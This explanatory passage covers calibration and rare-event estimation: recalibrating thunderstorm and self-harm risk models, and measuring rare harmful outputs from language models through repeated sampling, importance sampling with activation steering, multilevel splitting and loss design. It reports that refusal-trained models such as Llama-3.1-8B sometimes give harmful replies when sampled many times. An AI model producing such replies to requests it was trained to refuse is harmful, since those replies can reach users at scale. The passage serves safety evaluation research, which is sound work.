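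Without the correction, the model severely overestimated the chance of a thunderstorm at every forecast probability. The corrected forecasts were reliable near 0 and 1 and slightly too low below 0.6. Vahid Yousefnia and colleagues made no other adjustment to this model. They also built a simpler model that used only simulated radar reflectivity. After the same correction, the simpler model was well calibrated at low probabilities, but its forecasts above about 0.2 were too low. Fewer than 1% of the test cases had forecasts that high, and the researchers suspected that such cases had counted for too little in training.

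The formula assumes that the two datasets differ only in the proportion of cases with the event, so cases with the event look the same in both, as do cases without it. Random sampling of the non-events guarantees this, but using the model in another country does not. For OxSATS, adjusting the predicted odds from the Swedish suicide rate to the Oxford rate would reduce the 186 predicted deaths to about 117 and raise O/E from 0.57 to about 0.91. The lower base rate can therefore account for most of the overestimate, but the two hospital populations also differed in their recorded diagnoses and methods of self-harm.

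### Rare outputs of language models

People send language models billions of queries a day, so even a one-in-a-million output will occur. Researchers measuring such a probability face the same shortage of events. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When it gave 10,000 random replies per request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply. By the rule of three, even 10,000 safe replies to a request show only that the probability of a harmful one is below about 0.0003.

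Their faster method is importance sampling, which resembles the use of an enriched sample:

1. alter the model's internal activations so that harmful replies become more common;
2. draw replies from the altered model and have an automatic judge label each one as harmful or not;
3. weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one;
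4. add up the weights and divide by the number of replies.

Suppose harmful replies have a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the altered one. A sample of 500 replies from the original has a 95% chance of containing no harmful reply, while a sample of 500 from the altered model would contain about 50 on average. If each harmful reply has a weight of 0.001, those 50 give an estimate of 50 × 0.001/500, or 0.0001, with a relative error of about 13%. Sampling directly from the original model would take more than half a million replies to reach the same relative error.

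In practice the weights vary widely, and a few large ones can dominate the total, so the saving is smaller. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 replies are enough for probabilities around 0.0001. The evidence is weakest at that level because their direct estimates used 10,000 replies per request, which would yield one harmful reply on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison is much more convincing for probabilities around 0.01, where the same number of replies yields about 100 harmful ones.

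Mistakes by the judge also matter more when the event is rare. If the true probability is 0.0001 and the judge wrongly labels one safe reply in 10,000 as harmful, half of the apparent events are false. Sampling more replies won't remove that error.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study much rarer events. They asked how often, over random inputs, each of three small language models would rank a particular word or word fragment as the most likely to come next. The probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹. This benchmark, which Wu and Hilton introduced in 2025, uses 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) to establish the reference probabilities.

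Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 simulated internal states of the model, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats this with a stricter cutoff. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each stage. If half pass each time, the estimate after thirty stages is about 10⁻⁹. The states are simulated from a fitted distribution, so a poor fit in the tail can make the estimate badly wrong.

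Absolute error is a poor way to judge such estimates. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and a method returns zero, the squared error is 10⁻¹⁸. A 1% error on a probability of 10⁻⁵ gives a squared error of 10⁻¹⁴, which is 10,000 times as large. A logarithmic error treats equal ratios equally, but it is infinite when the estimate is zero, and methods that search through possible inputs often returned zero for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu therefore propose a loss that depends mainly on the ratio of the estimate to the truth and stays finite at zero. The user can also set how much more heavily the loss penalises underestimates than overestimates.

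That choice affects which method does better. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on two of the three models and tied on the third. When the loss penalised underestimates heavily, the earlier method did better because it tended to overestimate.

The rarest reference probabilities are themselves very noisy, even with 4.3 billion inputs:

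| True probability | Expected events | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% |

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison using only targets with at least 20 events, and again with at least 50, which limits the relative error of the reference to about 22% and 14% respectively. With these restrictions, splitting no longer consistently did better under the roughly symmetric loss. When they grouped the targets by event count, splitting still did better on all three models for targets with 50 to 200 events, but the earlier method was competitive or better for some models at higher counts.

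Choosing targets by their observed counts also introduces bias. The benchmark includes only targets with a reference probability of at least 10⁻⁹, which means at least five events. A target with a true probability of half that minimum probability would average about two events but would reach five about 7% of the time. Its reference probability would then be more than double the true one, so an accurate estimate would look like a serious underestimate.
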